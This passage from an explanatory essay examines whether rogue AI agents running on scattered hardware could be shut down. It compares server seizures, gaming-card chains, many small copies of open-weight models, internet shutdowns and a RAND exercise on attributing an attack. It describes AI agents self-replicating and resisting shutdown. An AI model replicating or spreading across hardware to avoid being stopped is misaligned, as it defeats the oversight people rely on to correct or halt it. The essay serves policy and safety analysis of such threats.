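The loss of shutdownability depends mainly on the last claim. Kryś and colleagues are cautious about how far the trend will go. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because those companies can adopt any useful method that decentralized projects invent, and they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant.

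*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more pessimistic possibility, in which governments lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Covenant-72B is weak support for that forecast because its training run was much smaller than a frontier run. A frontier run would still need an enormous number of chips, wherever they were.

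### Could anyone shut down a scattered model?

Shutting down servers would still disrupt a model like K3, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* says this becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. If the authorities seized a B300 server, about 48 sessions would stop and the agents would have to replace expensive equipment. A chain of gaming cards would be more fragile, since losing one of its 55 cards would stop all 32 sessions unless there was a spare.

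The claim is closer to the truth for a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B. Each of 50,000 cards could run a complete copy, so removing one would stop only two sessions. Eliminating such a population might be impossible in practice, but its agents would be much less capable than the frontier models available to the people looking for them.

Nobody can delete every copy of an open-weight model. But a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, so the realistic aim is to limit how many rogue copies are running, as security teams already do with malware. This work would have to continue indefinitely, because the model could be restarted from any surviving copy.

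Shutting down large parts of the internet would be a last resort. It would cut rogue agents off from their income and from one another, but a server with power could keep running the model locally. Deliveries of food and medicine would also break down, because they depend on the same networks.

A more targeted response requires knowing who or what is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because other countries' responses would depend on it. There might be little time to develop tools for attribution during a crisis. If the number of copies of a model doubled every three days unchecked, one copy would become 8,000 in less than six weeks.
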